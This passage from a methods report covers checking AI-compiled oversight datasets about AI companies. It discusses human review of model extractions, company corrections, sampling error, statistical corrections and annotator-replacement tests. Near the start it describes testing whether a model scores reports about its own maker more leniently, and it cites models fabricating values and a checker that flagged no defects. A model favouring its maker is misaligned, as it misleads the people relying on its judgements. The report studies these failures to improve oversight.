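| Northlake's model | 2.7 | 3.0 | −0.3 |
| Unrelated model | 2.9 | 3.0 | −0.1 |

Both models are milder when the report names Northlake, perhaps because it has a better reputation. Only the additional 0.2 points from Northlake's model suggest that it favours its maker. The second checker is necessary because a name can affect any model. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), for example, Gemini gave its highest score to ChatGPT's text when the label credited it to Claude.

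The project should also look at the individual reports, because large effects in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. When Popov put different names on four human-written documents, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored them only 0.10 points lower on average under its own name than under a rival's. But it scored a book extract 0.56 points lower under its own name and an exam answer 0.75 points higher.

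Swapping names works only if the model can't recognise the real company from other details, so the project also has to change the names of products and executives, and avoid famous incidents. It can't test a search agent this way, because the live web still has the real names. The closest substitute is to have another company's agent repeat the search. For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, that would mean running a GPT or Gemini agent on the same six companies and checking whether any lead Claude has over it is larger for Anthropic than for the other five.

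## Does human review catch the model's errors?

Most projects rely on people to catch a model's mistakes. People catch most copying errors, but they often accept values the model got by misapplying a rule, and they overlook many facts that the model left out. The number of errors that get through depends partly on what reviewers see before they decide.

### Four ways to divide the work

| Arrangement | Errors it can reveal | Errors it tends to leave |
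|---|---|---|
| The model extracts and a person verifies every field | Wrong, misplaced and invented values | Facts the model left out, and plausible answers that the person accepts too readily |
| A person extracts and the model screens the result | Human mistakes that the model flags | Anything the model doesn't flag |
| Both extract separately and an adjudicator settles differences | Any error that makes their answers differ | Errors they both made |
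| The model works alone and people spot-check | Roughly how common errors are, and mistakes that recur often | Almost every individual error outside the sample |

Suppose a model overlooks the energy figure for Northlake, the invented company, and writes "not disclosed". A verifier has no cited page to open and will probably accept the answer. A person who searches separately may find the figure, and the mistake will then show up as a difference between the two answers. A spot check of 50 fields out of 1,000 has a 5% chance of including that field.

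The AI Agent Index used a version of the second arrangement, but its annotators checked the sources for every field, whether or not GPT-5.2 had flagged it. Checking only the flagged fields saves a lot of work but leaves any errors the model missed in the dataset, however careful the reviewers are.

Studies of human data extraction suggest that a second reader reduces errors. Gartlehner (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, cites error rates of 34% to 36% when one person extracts the data, 16% to 24% when a second person verifies it, and 14% to 16% when two people extract it independently. These ranges come from different studies, so the small advantage of independent extraction over verification may not be real. Two people can also miss a lot, according to a trial with 100 postgraduate students titled *Double data extraction was insufficient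 for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024).

### Sixty errors in 1,000 fields

Suppose a model fills in 1,000 fields and gets 60 wrong. A reviewer reads every field, corrects 42 of the errors (70%), and wrongly changes 5 of the 940 correct values.

Errors left = 60 − 42 + 5 = 23

One reading cuts the error rate from 6% to 2.3%, which is a good result, but it depends heavily on the reviewer rarely changing correct values. If the reviewer wrongly changed 5% of them instead of 0.5%, that would add 47 errors and leave 65 in total, more than the 60 the model made. With these numbers, review adds more errors than it removes once the reviewer wrongly changes more than about 4.5% of the correct values (42 / 940).

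Now suppose the model marks 150 fields as uncertain, and 40 of its 60 errors are among them. The same reviewer reads only those 150.

| Review | Fields read | Errors fixed | New errors | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Every field | 1,000 | 42 | 5 | 23 |
| Flagged fields only | 150 | 28 | 1 | 33 |

Reading 15% of the fields gives nearly three-quarters of the benefit, so a small team could reasonably choose it. But 20 of the 33 remaining errors are in fields that nobody read, and the team shouldn't describe those fields as human-reviewed.

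### The *Annals* study

The best evidence on having a model extract data and a person verify it comes from a 2025 study by Gartlehner and colleagues in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. The researchers built the experiment into six systematic reviews that teams were already carrying out, a design called a "study within reviews". The reviews covered subjects from bereavement care to hospital infections and included 9,341 data items from 63 studies.

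Each study went through two separate processes, one in which people extracted all the data and one in which Claude extracted the data and a person verified it. The blinded adjudicators then compared the results and checked the published article wherever the results differed. The teams used Claude 2.1, 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet, all now old. The breakdown by type of error and the median times in this table come from Gartlehner's talk.

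| Result | Claude, then a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Recall of the available data | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Precision | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculation | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

The two-point advantage in accuracy is less certain than the published margin of error implies. That margin, about 0.6 points either way, was calculated as if all 9,341 items were independent, but they came from only 63 studies, so the real margin is wider. A safer conclusion is that the assisted process was about as accurate as people alone and took a third less time.

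The assisted process was faster in five of the six reviews. In the other, on nerve blocks after heart and chest surgery, it took a median of 85 minutes, compared with 60 minutes without assistance. Gartlehner and colleagues also had trouble tracking time consistently.

Fabricated values were a small but worrying part of the results, at 0.8%. About 75 of them got past the person checking Claude's work, compared with about 47 in the human-only process. Missed data was a much larger problem in both processes.

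The study doesn't show how well people catch a model's errors, because its published results don't include Claude's error rate before verification. The 9% of items that were still incorrect afterward could mean that reviewers fixed most of the errors in a poor extraction, or that they approved a good one without checking it carefully. The adjudicators also rechecked the articles only where the two processes disagreed, so a mistake that both made would have counted as correct.

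### Trials since then

*Human Versus Artificial Intelligence for Data Extraction in Systematic Literature Reviews* (Mishra, Vats and Wang), presented at ISPOR Europe in November 2026, reviewed research published since January 2025 and found seven studies that compared AI-assisted extraction with human work. One study reported 98.2% precision, 96.6% recall and a drop in extraction time from about 240 minutes to 4.5 minutes per article. At the low end, accuracy on regulatory and clinical trial tasks was between 37.0% and 66.7%.

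The review by Mishra and colleagues also cites the *Annals* results (an accuracy of 91.0% against 89.0% and a saving of 41 minutes), so it isn't separate support for them. It concludes that human oversight remains essential because the models still invented values, left data out and got complex outcomes wrong. Those errors are a good reason to want a reviewer, but the abstract doesn't report how many of them reviewers caught.

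A randomised trial from July 2026, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* (Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues), adds little evidence. Five experienced reviewers filled in forms about articles on mpox, with or without a summary by OpenAI's o3. The adjusted time saving was 7.9 minutes per article, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 minutes slower to 17.3 minutes faster.

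Accuracy was 100% in both groups, and a trial without mistakes can't test whether reviewers notice them. Only nine of the 20 tasks used the model, and a method that got one task in ten wrong would still get all nine right 39% of the time. The trial also used only the simple fields that Challener and O'Horo criticised.

Two larger tests should be more informative. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is so far only a protocol, published in June, for comparing extraction by Claude Sonnet 4.6 plus a human verifier with human-only extraction on 100 trials of treatments for children. The researchers will also give Claude its own extractions, including known errors, to see whether it can find the errors without a person.

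The other is Cochrane's trial of AI tools in about 15 of its review updates. Cochrane initially chose Laser AI and Nested Knowledge from 48 submissions, and planned to have results in late 2026.

### When reviewers have already seen an answer

Anchoring is the tendency of a person's judgement to drift towards an answer they have already seen. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) measured it in an experiment with 410 paid online annotators, who made more than 7,000 annotations on subjective questions. Only some of the annotators saw labels suggested by a language model. Seeing the suggestions made them more confident but no faster, and shifted their labels strongly towards the model's.

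The researchers then used both sets of human labels to score the model. Its F1 score, which can range from 0 to 1, was up to 0.56 higher on some labels when the human labelers had seen its suggestions. An incident database's maintainers could overestimate a model's accuracy in the same way if they have people approve its severity ratings and then count the approvals as evidence of accuracy.

Facts are harder to argue about, but people still approve wrong ones. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports, a task very close to verifying an oversight dataset. Each person saw ten tables, each with a value "according to the AI". The researchers had chosen the values themselves and planted errors of the kinds that real models had made on the same task. The last column gives invented equivalents.

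| Planted error | Share caught | Similar error about Northlake |
|---|---|---|
| A typing mistake, such as confused digits | 82% | 4.1 GWh becomes 4.7 GWh |
| A real value from the wrong year or category | About 77% | The small model's energy use, recorded for the large one |
| A value that breaks the rules in the instructions | 31% | The total for all data centres, accepted as the figure for the final run |

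People missed more than two-thirds of the errors that required applying the rules, even though the rules were on the screen the whole time. The same weakness led them to mark correct values as errors. To see why one value was correct, people had to know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% accepted it.

If a model made 20 errors of each type, reviewers with these catch rates would find 38 of the 60 and miss 22. Misapplied rules would rise from a third of the errors before review to nearly two-thirds (14 of 22) afterwards. A project that has people check its data should therefore expect most of the remaining errors to be misapplied rules, and shouldn't judge the data by how few typing mistakes it contains.

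The exact percentages won't apply to an index team. The participants weren't specialists, and each figure comes from a handful of tables. More than half of the scored values were wrong, far more than a real reviewer would see. Everyone also saw a suggested value, so the experiment shows how many errors people let through but not whether they would have done better starting from an empty field.

Beck and colleagues' comparisons between groups are more useful:

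- Some people had to supply the right value whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer values, so they missed more errors but also spoiled fewer correct values. Overall accuracy hardly changed.
- People with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors. Sceptics were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct values.
- A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference. Neither did making the first three values all right or all wrong, so an early run of mistakes didn't put people on their guard.

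The first result suggests an easy change for projects where missing an error is worse than rechecking a correct value. Reviewers can mark a field as doubtful without finding the right answer, and someone else can resolve it. This also keeps reviewers from directly introducing new errors.

The second result is harder to act on, since a project team can't recruit only people who dislike AI. But it can avoid leaving all the checking to the person who built the pipeline.

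For fields that require judgement, the most direct protection against anchoring is to have the reviewer record an answer before seeing the model's. This takes about as much work as filling in the field by hand, so it makes sense to do it only for the fields that matter most, such as outside safety testing or severity of harm. Reviewers can verify names and dates with the model's answer in view.

### What the guidance for systematic reviewers asks

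*Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) gives the joint position of four organisations that set standards for systematic reviews: Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Under this position, reviewers may use AI if they can demonstrate that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. They remain responsible for the result, and a person has to oversee the AI's work.

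Reviewers must also report any use of AI that makes or suggests a judgement, which includes extracting data. The report should give the tool's name, version and date of use, what it did, the evidence that it works for this purpose, its limitations, and any interest the reviewers have in it. Where practical, they should publish the prompts and outputs too.

The position supports a more detailed set of recommendations called RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis), whose latest guidance came out in March 2026. Cochrane's summary lists five categories of use, from "acceptable for use" to "not acceptable for use". Two of the categories in between are easy to confuse:

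- "Human verification required" means that people must check the output before using it. Typically, someone has to read all of it, so checking only flagged fields would usually fall short.
- "Requires validation within the review" means that the team must measure how well the tool performs on the review at hand and find the result adequate, for example as good as a person's work.

Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, put drafting text in the first of these categories, and screening, data extraction and quality assessment in the second. A team using a model for extraction therefore needs evidence from its own material that the process works, and saying that a person looked over the output isn't enough. This requirement is sensible given how many errors reviewers missed in the experiments.

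The guidance sets no threshold for acceptable accuracy, and Thomas and Hair acknowledge that the field has no consensus on one. A threshold would have to depend on the use, since an error in a company's address matters less than one in its safety record.

People who compile data about AI companies don't have to follow these standards, but they could adopt them with few changes. By those standards, the AI Agent Index did well on disclosure but less well on validation, because it didn't measure how many errors the process found or missed.

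### Can companies correct the rest?

Indexed companies know their own documents better than reviewers do, so sending them a draft is an easy way to find missed disclosures. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, the companies' responses covered an average of 18.9 indicators and account for nearly a quarter of the final average score (9.71 of 40.69 points).

Wan and colleagues also found that companies that engaged more with the process scored considerably higher, and they take this to mean that scores depend a good deal on effort. More open companies may be more willing to engage, but a company's missed disclosures are also counted only if it replies.

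Companies have little reason to contest generous scores, so their corrections can make the data more accurate but the scores more biased. Suppose a company deserves 40 points out of 100, with one point per indicator. The index team wrongly gives it a zero on six indicators and a point on six others. The company then contests five of the wrong zeros and none of the wrong points. If the team accepts these corrections, the number of errors falls from twelve to seven, but the company's total rises from the correct 40 to 45.

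| | Wrong zeros | Wrong points | Total errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the company replies | 6 | 6 | 12 | 40 |
| After | 1 | 6 | 7 | 45 |

Five of the 12 errors are gone, but the score is now five points too high. A rival with the same disclosures and initial errors would stay at 40 if it never replied, and readers would wrongly conclude that it was less open.

Company review is therefore a good check on a model that misses disclosures, but a poor check on one that accepts vague statements as sufficient, because a project can't count on companies to object to lenient scores.

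A dataset's compilers can't count on developers to reply to requests for corrections. The AI Agent Index gave developers four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% had responded by publication. A developer's silence may be slight evidence that its entry is right, particularly for the 25 agents listed as having no published internal safety results, since a developer that had published some could have sent a link. But the request may never have reached anyone who knew whether the entry was right.

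An index can offset some of this bias by rechecking the points it awarded as well as the zeros. If a company contests ten zeros, for example, a reviewer could also recheck ten randomly chosen points that the company received. The index could also open the draft to outside researchers and rival companies, who have more reason to challenge a generous score. It could then publish each company's score before and after corrections, so that readers can see how much the company's reply changed the score.

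## How can the remaining error be measured and corrected?

Some errors remain after human review and companies' replies. A project can estimate how many by having people check a random sample of finished records against their sources. With enough human labels, it can also correct totals and averages, though not individual records.

### Sampling the records the model accepted

The checker in the first section's example left ten errors among the 865 records it didn't flag. A team that reads only the flagged records will miss them, so the sample has to include unflagged records too. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an extreme case where a model checking the work of AI transaction agents flagged nothing in a batch in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

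Errors among accepted records are usually rare, so a small sample can miss them all. A random 100 of those 865 records would contain no errors 29% of the time. If n sampled records contain no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence (the "rule of three"). An error-free sample of 100 therefore shows only that the rate is below about 3%, and it takes 300 to show that it is below about 1%. The rule works because, if 1% of records were wrong, 300 sampled records would all be correct only 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰).

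When the sample does contain errors, the Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate. If p is the share of the sample that is correct and n is the sample size, the 95% interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Correct in the sample | Observed accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 80% | 77% to 82% |

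The MIT AI Risk Initiative's pilot used ten incidents. A model that matches the experts on eight of ten could be right anywhere from barely half the time to almost always, and even that range assumes the incidents were sampled at random. The Initiative chose them to cover every risk domain, which is sensible for finding problems but gives rare domains too much weight in a simple average.

The formula also assumes that the sampled items are independent, but fields from the same record usually aren't. A project that samples several fields per record should calculate the interval by resampling whole records. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did the equivalent for a model that compared items from peer reviews, resampling the 82 papers under review instead of the individual comparisons.

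### Separate samples for the fields that matter

Suppose a dataset has 900 easy fields, such as names and dates, and 100 hard ones on external safety testing. If the model makes errors in 1% of the easy fields and 20% of the hard ones, its overall error rate is 2.9%. That figure is accurate, but a regulator who cares about safety testing needs the error rate for the hard fields.

A random sample of 100 fields would include only about ten of the hard ones. If two of those were wrong, the interval for their error rate would run from 6% to 51%. The project would do better to draw 100 fields at random from the easy group and check all 100 hard ones. It can still get an overall rate by weighting each group by its share of the dataset:

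0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%

Pooling the 200 checked fields would give an error rate of 10.5%, because hard fields make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the dataset. The same approach works for languages, companies and years, and it matters most where readers will make comparisons.

### What errors do to an index

Suppose a model scores the Foundation Model Transparency Index alone. It credits 90% of the disclosures a company has made (its sensitivity) and correctly gives a zero to 95% of the indicators the company hasn't satisfied (its specificity). With 100 indicators, a company's expected score is:

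0.90 × true score + 0.05 × (100 − true score) = 5 + 0.85 × true score

The table applies this to three scores from the 2025 index, taken as the true values. Wan and colleagues gave IBM 95, the highest score in the index's history.

| Company | True score | Points wrongly lost | Points wrongly gained | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI or Midjourney | 14 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 16.9 |
| A company near the average | 40 | 4 | 3 | 39 |
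| IBM | 95 | 9.5 | 0.25 | 85.75 |

The average score for all 13 companies would barely change, from 40.7 to 39.6, so nobody would notice the errors from it. But the gap between the best and worst scores would shrink from 81 points to 69. With these error rates, companies scoring below 33 would gain points and those above 33 would lose them, so the most secretive companies would benefit.

An accurate total is weak evidence that the individual records are right, because errors can cancel out. The company with 40 points has about seven wrong indicators, but its score is only one point off. Errors also partly cancelled out in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), where a model checked whether items suggested by recommendation systems were in a catalogue. It made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but the overall rate changed by only four percentage points.

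### Reversing the formula

If a project knows its model's sensitivity and specificity, it can work backwards from the observed score. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen correction, after the two researchers who proposed it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For IBM, this gives (0.8575 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.95, the original score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the correction for language models that grade answers, and gives a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the two error rates. A project has to estimate those rates from human labels, and it needs many labels if the model is fairly weak. In one of the paper's examples, a model with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity labels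 30% of items positive. Getting an interval less than ten points wide then takes about 200 human labels, even if the model labels an unlimited number of items.

Low scores are especially sensitive to errors in the specificity estimate. If the project in the example believed that its model's specificity was 90% instead of 95%, it would "correct" xAI's score from 16.9 to 8.6, while IBM's would hardly change. The correction can even produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated specificity for one catalogue from only three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue were below zero.

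The correction assumes the same error rates for every company, which is a more serious problem for an index. Suppose Northlake and a rival both deserve 40 points. Northlake puts its disclosures in one clear report, so the model finds 95% of them. The rival scatters its disclosures over many pages, and the model finds 75%. Specificity is 95% for both.

| | Northlake | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 40 | 40 |
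| Model's expected score | 41 | 33 |
| Corrected with the average sensitivity (85%) | 45 | 35 |
| Corrected with each company's own sensitivity | 40 | 40 |

Correcting two models' scores with the same error rates can widen a false gap between them, as it does here from eight points to ten. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports the same failure in real data. In one test, Mistral Large judged Gemma 3's and Qwen 2.5's answers to biology questions. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded any lead for Gemma. Correcting each model with its own error rates avoided that false certainty, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, which was too wide to show which model was more accurate.

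Fiedler recommends checking the judge's sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each model it grades before comparing the models. This number is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. In the biology test, it was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's, which was a clear warning against comparing the two.

The editor of an index of 13 companies, choosing how to spend a week of expert time, would probably find the correction more trouble than it is worth.

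Each company would need its own human-labelled sample. Even if the error rates were known perfectly, chance would leave a margin of about six points either way on a company with 40 points. The correction also can't identify which indicators are wrong, so it wouldn't help settle a dispute with a company. There are only 1,300 values to score, so people should check them all.

### Prediction-powered inference

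Correction is more useful for incident databases, because they are too large for people to label in full and their users often want totals. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that combines model labels on every record with human labels on a random sample. In an invented example, a project wants to know what share of 1,600 incidents involved physical harm.

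1. The model labels all 1,600 incidents and answers "yes" for 480 of them, or 30%.
2. People label a random 200 without seeing the model's answers, and say "yes" for 50, or 25%.
3. The project looks up the model's answers for the same 200. It said "yes" for 64, or 32%, which is seven points too high.
4. The project subtracts that difference from the model's overall figure: 30% − 7% = 23%.

| 200 sampled incidents | Person: yes | Person: no | Total |
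|---|---|---|---|
| Model: yes | 45 | 19 | 64 |
| Model: no | 5 | 131 | 136 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The margin of error is about 4.4 points either way, compared with 5.6 for the 200 human labels alone. The margin is smaller because the model's labels on the other 1,400 incidents show that the sample contained, by chance, slightly too many cases of apparent physical harm.

The method gives an unbiased estimate even when the model is biased, because the sample measures the bias, but a poor model makes the estimate less precise. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) describes a version that gives the model's labels less weight when they are less informative, and is essentially never worse than using human labels alone. In the example, this version would give the model's labels about two-thirds of full weight, for an estimate of 23.7% and a margin of 3.9 points.

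*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for how many human labels a project needs. Using the model's labels reduces that number by a fraction of roughly R², the squared correlation between the model's labels and the human ones. In the example, R² is about 0.5, so the project needs about half as many human labels as it would without the model.

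The sample has to be random, and the human labels have to be right. If people and the model overlook the same harms, the estimate will be too low, and the interval around it won't account for the error. Comparing two companies or two years also requires a human-labeled sample from each.

### False conclusions from model labels

Without such a correction, researchers who analyse model-labelled data can easily reach the wrong conclusion. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos lean further right than another's. Judged against results from human labels, the conclusions were wrong for about 31% of hypotheses with the most capable models and about half with the small ones. In most of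 these cases, the analysis missed a real effect.

Newer models are probably more accurate than those, but accuracy explained little of the risk of a wrong result. Results close to the threshold for statistical significance were the most likely to be wrong. By choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt, a researcher could also have produced a "significant" result for 94% of the hypotheses where no effect existed. An oversight project should therefore settle on its model and prompt before it sees how companies compare.

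Baumann and colleagues also found limits to the remedies. Using just 100 human labels and no model labels kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without correction. Statistical corrections reduced false positives to the intended level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. This tradeoff is often reasonable for a dataset that names companies, since a false accusation usually does more harm than an inconclusive result.

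The pattern of errors can matter more than their number. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated a drug study in which the true effect on side effects was 1.0. A labeller that was 85% accurate and made random mistakes gave an estimate of 0.62. Two other labellers were each 94% accurate. The one that mostly missed side effects in patients who took the drug gave 0.37, and the one that mostly missed them in the comparison group gave 1.43. A model that overlooks harms mainly in Chinese-language reports would distort a comparison of Chinese and American companies in the same way.

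Similar effects occurred in real studies. When eight models rescored pupils' essays from a trial of a reading programme, the estimated benefit ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 from human scores. In a study of Russian state television, human labels showed that officials were more likely to appear in good economic news than in bad. Labels from two of the eight models reversed that finding.

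### Can a model replace one of the annotators?

A project may also want a yes or no answer on whether a model can do an annotator's job. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out each annotator in turn and measures how often the model agrees with the remaining annotators at least as well as the omitted one did. The model passes if it does well enough against at least half of the annotators.

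"Well enough" includes an allowance for the model's lower cost. When the annotators are experts, the recommended allowance is 0.2, so a model can pass even if it matches the group less often than the expert it would replace. That is generous for a field such as outside safety testing, where a project could choose a smaller allowance. In a single dataset of skin lesion images, every model tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with shape, which is another reason to test each field separately.

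The original test requires the same people to label every item, which rarely happens in a large database. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement in November. It takes three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the model's, and checks whether the three labels then agree less. By default, it tolerates a 10% increase in disagreement.

The study tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, and with each model's best prompt they passed in 95. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets, but on some of the others no model passed. About 100 items were often enough for the test. The test worked well on one image dataset with known correct answers. Of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, 8 passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

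Passing the test means the model is about as good as another annotator from the same group, so a pass is weak evidence of accuracy if the group is unreliable. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, and in their simulations even random answers began to pass when agreement fell below 0.1. The test also can't detect mistakes the model shares with the human annotators. Neither the MIT pilot nor the Foundation Model Transparency Index could run it on existing labels, because each had only two people per item.

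### When a new model creates a trend

Replacing the model can make the data show a change that didn't happen. For example, if a project switches models between 2025 and 2026, the measured share of incidents that cause severe harm may change even if the true share is 20% in both years.

| Year | Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Share labelled severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Old | 80% | 98% | 94% | 17.6% |
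| 2026 | New | 95% | 93% | 93% | 24.6% |

The chart would show a 40% rise in the share of severe incidents even though the actual share had not changed. The two models are almost equally accurate, so comparing their accuracy before the switch would have given no warning.

The simplest remedy is to reclassify all the old records with the new model, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative plans to do. If that costs too much, the project can run both models on a fixed set of human-labelled records and use the results to adjust each year's figures. Fiedler notes that this needs no new human labels, since only the model has changed. But the set will become less representative as new kinds of incident appear, so the project should add some recent records each year.

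Reclassifying all the incidents with one model doesn't remove every false trend, because the model's error rates can still differ by year. It may have learned about famous older incidents in training, while recent ones may have only one short news report. Comparing its labels with human labels on a sample from each year would reveal any such differences.

People can create the same problem by changing the method. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the team had also changed the indicators, the companies and how it gathered information. Six companies scored in both years lost between 2 points (Amazon) and 37 (Mistral), so the mix of companies can't explain the whole fall. To separate the effect of the new indicators from a real increase in secrecy, the team would have to score the 2024 disclosures under the 2025 rules.

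### What a dataset should publish

Readers can judge or repeat this work only if the project publishes enough detail. The examples come from the invented incident database above.

| What to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, its settings and the dates on which it labelled the records |
| Prompt | The full text, including the labelling rules, with a dated list of changes |
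| Sources | For each value, the link, the date of access, a saved copy where the law allows, and the supporting passage |
| Sample | "200 of 1,600 incidents, drawn at random; the labellers didn't see the model's answers" |
| Error rates by field | "Physical harm: sensitivity 45 of 50 (90%, interval 79% to 96%); specificity 131 of 150 (87%, interval 81% to 92%)" |
| Corrections | "Model's figure 30%, corrected figure 23%, by prediction-powered inference", and a log of every record changed after publication |

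The counts matter as much as the percentages because they let readers calculate their own intervals. A dataset that compares companies or years should also give the error rates for each company or year. If those rates are high or very different, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than looking for the correction that gives the most convenient answer.

Publishing the human labels would let outsiders test other models on them, but future models may then learn the answers in training. A project can avoid this by publishing most of the labelled records and keeping a random sample private for its own tests.
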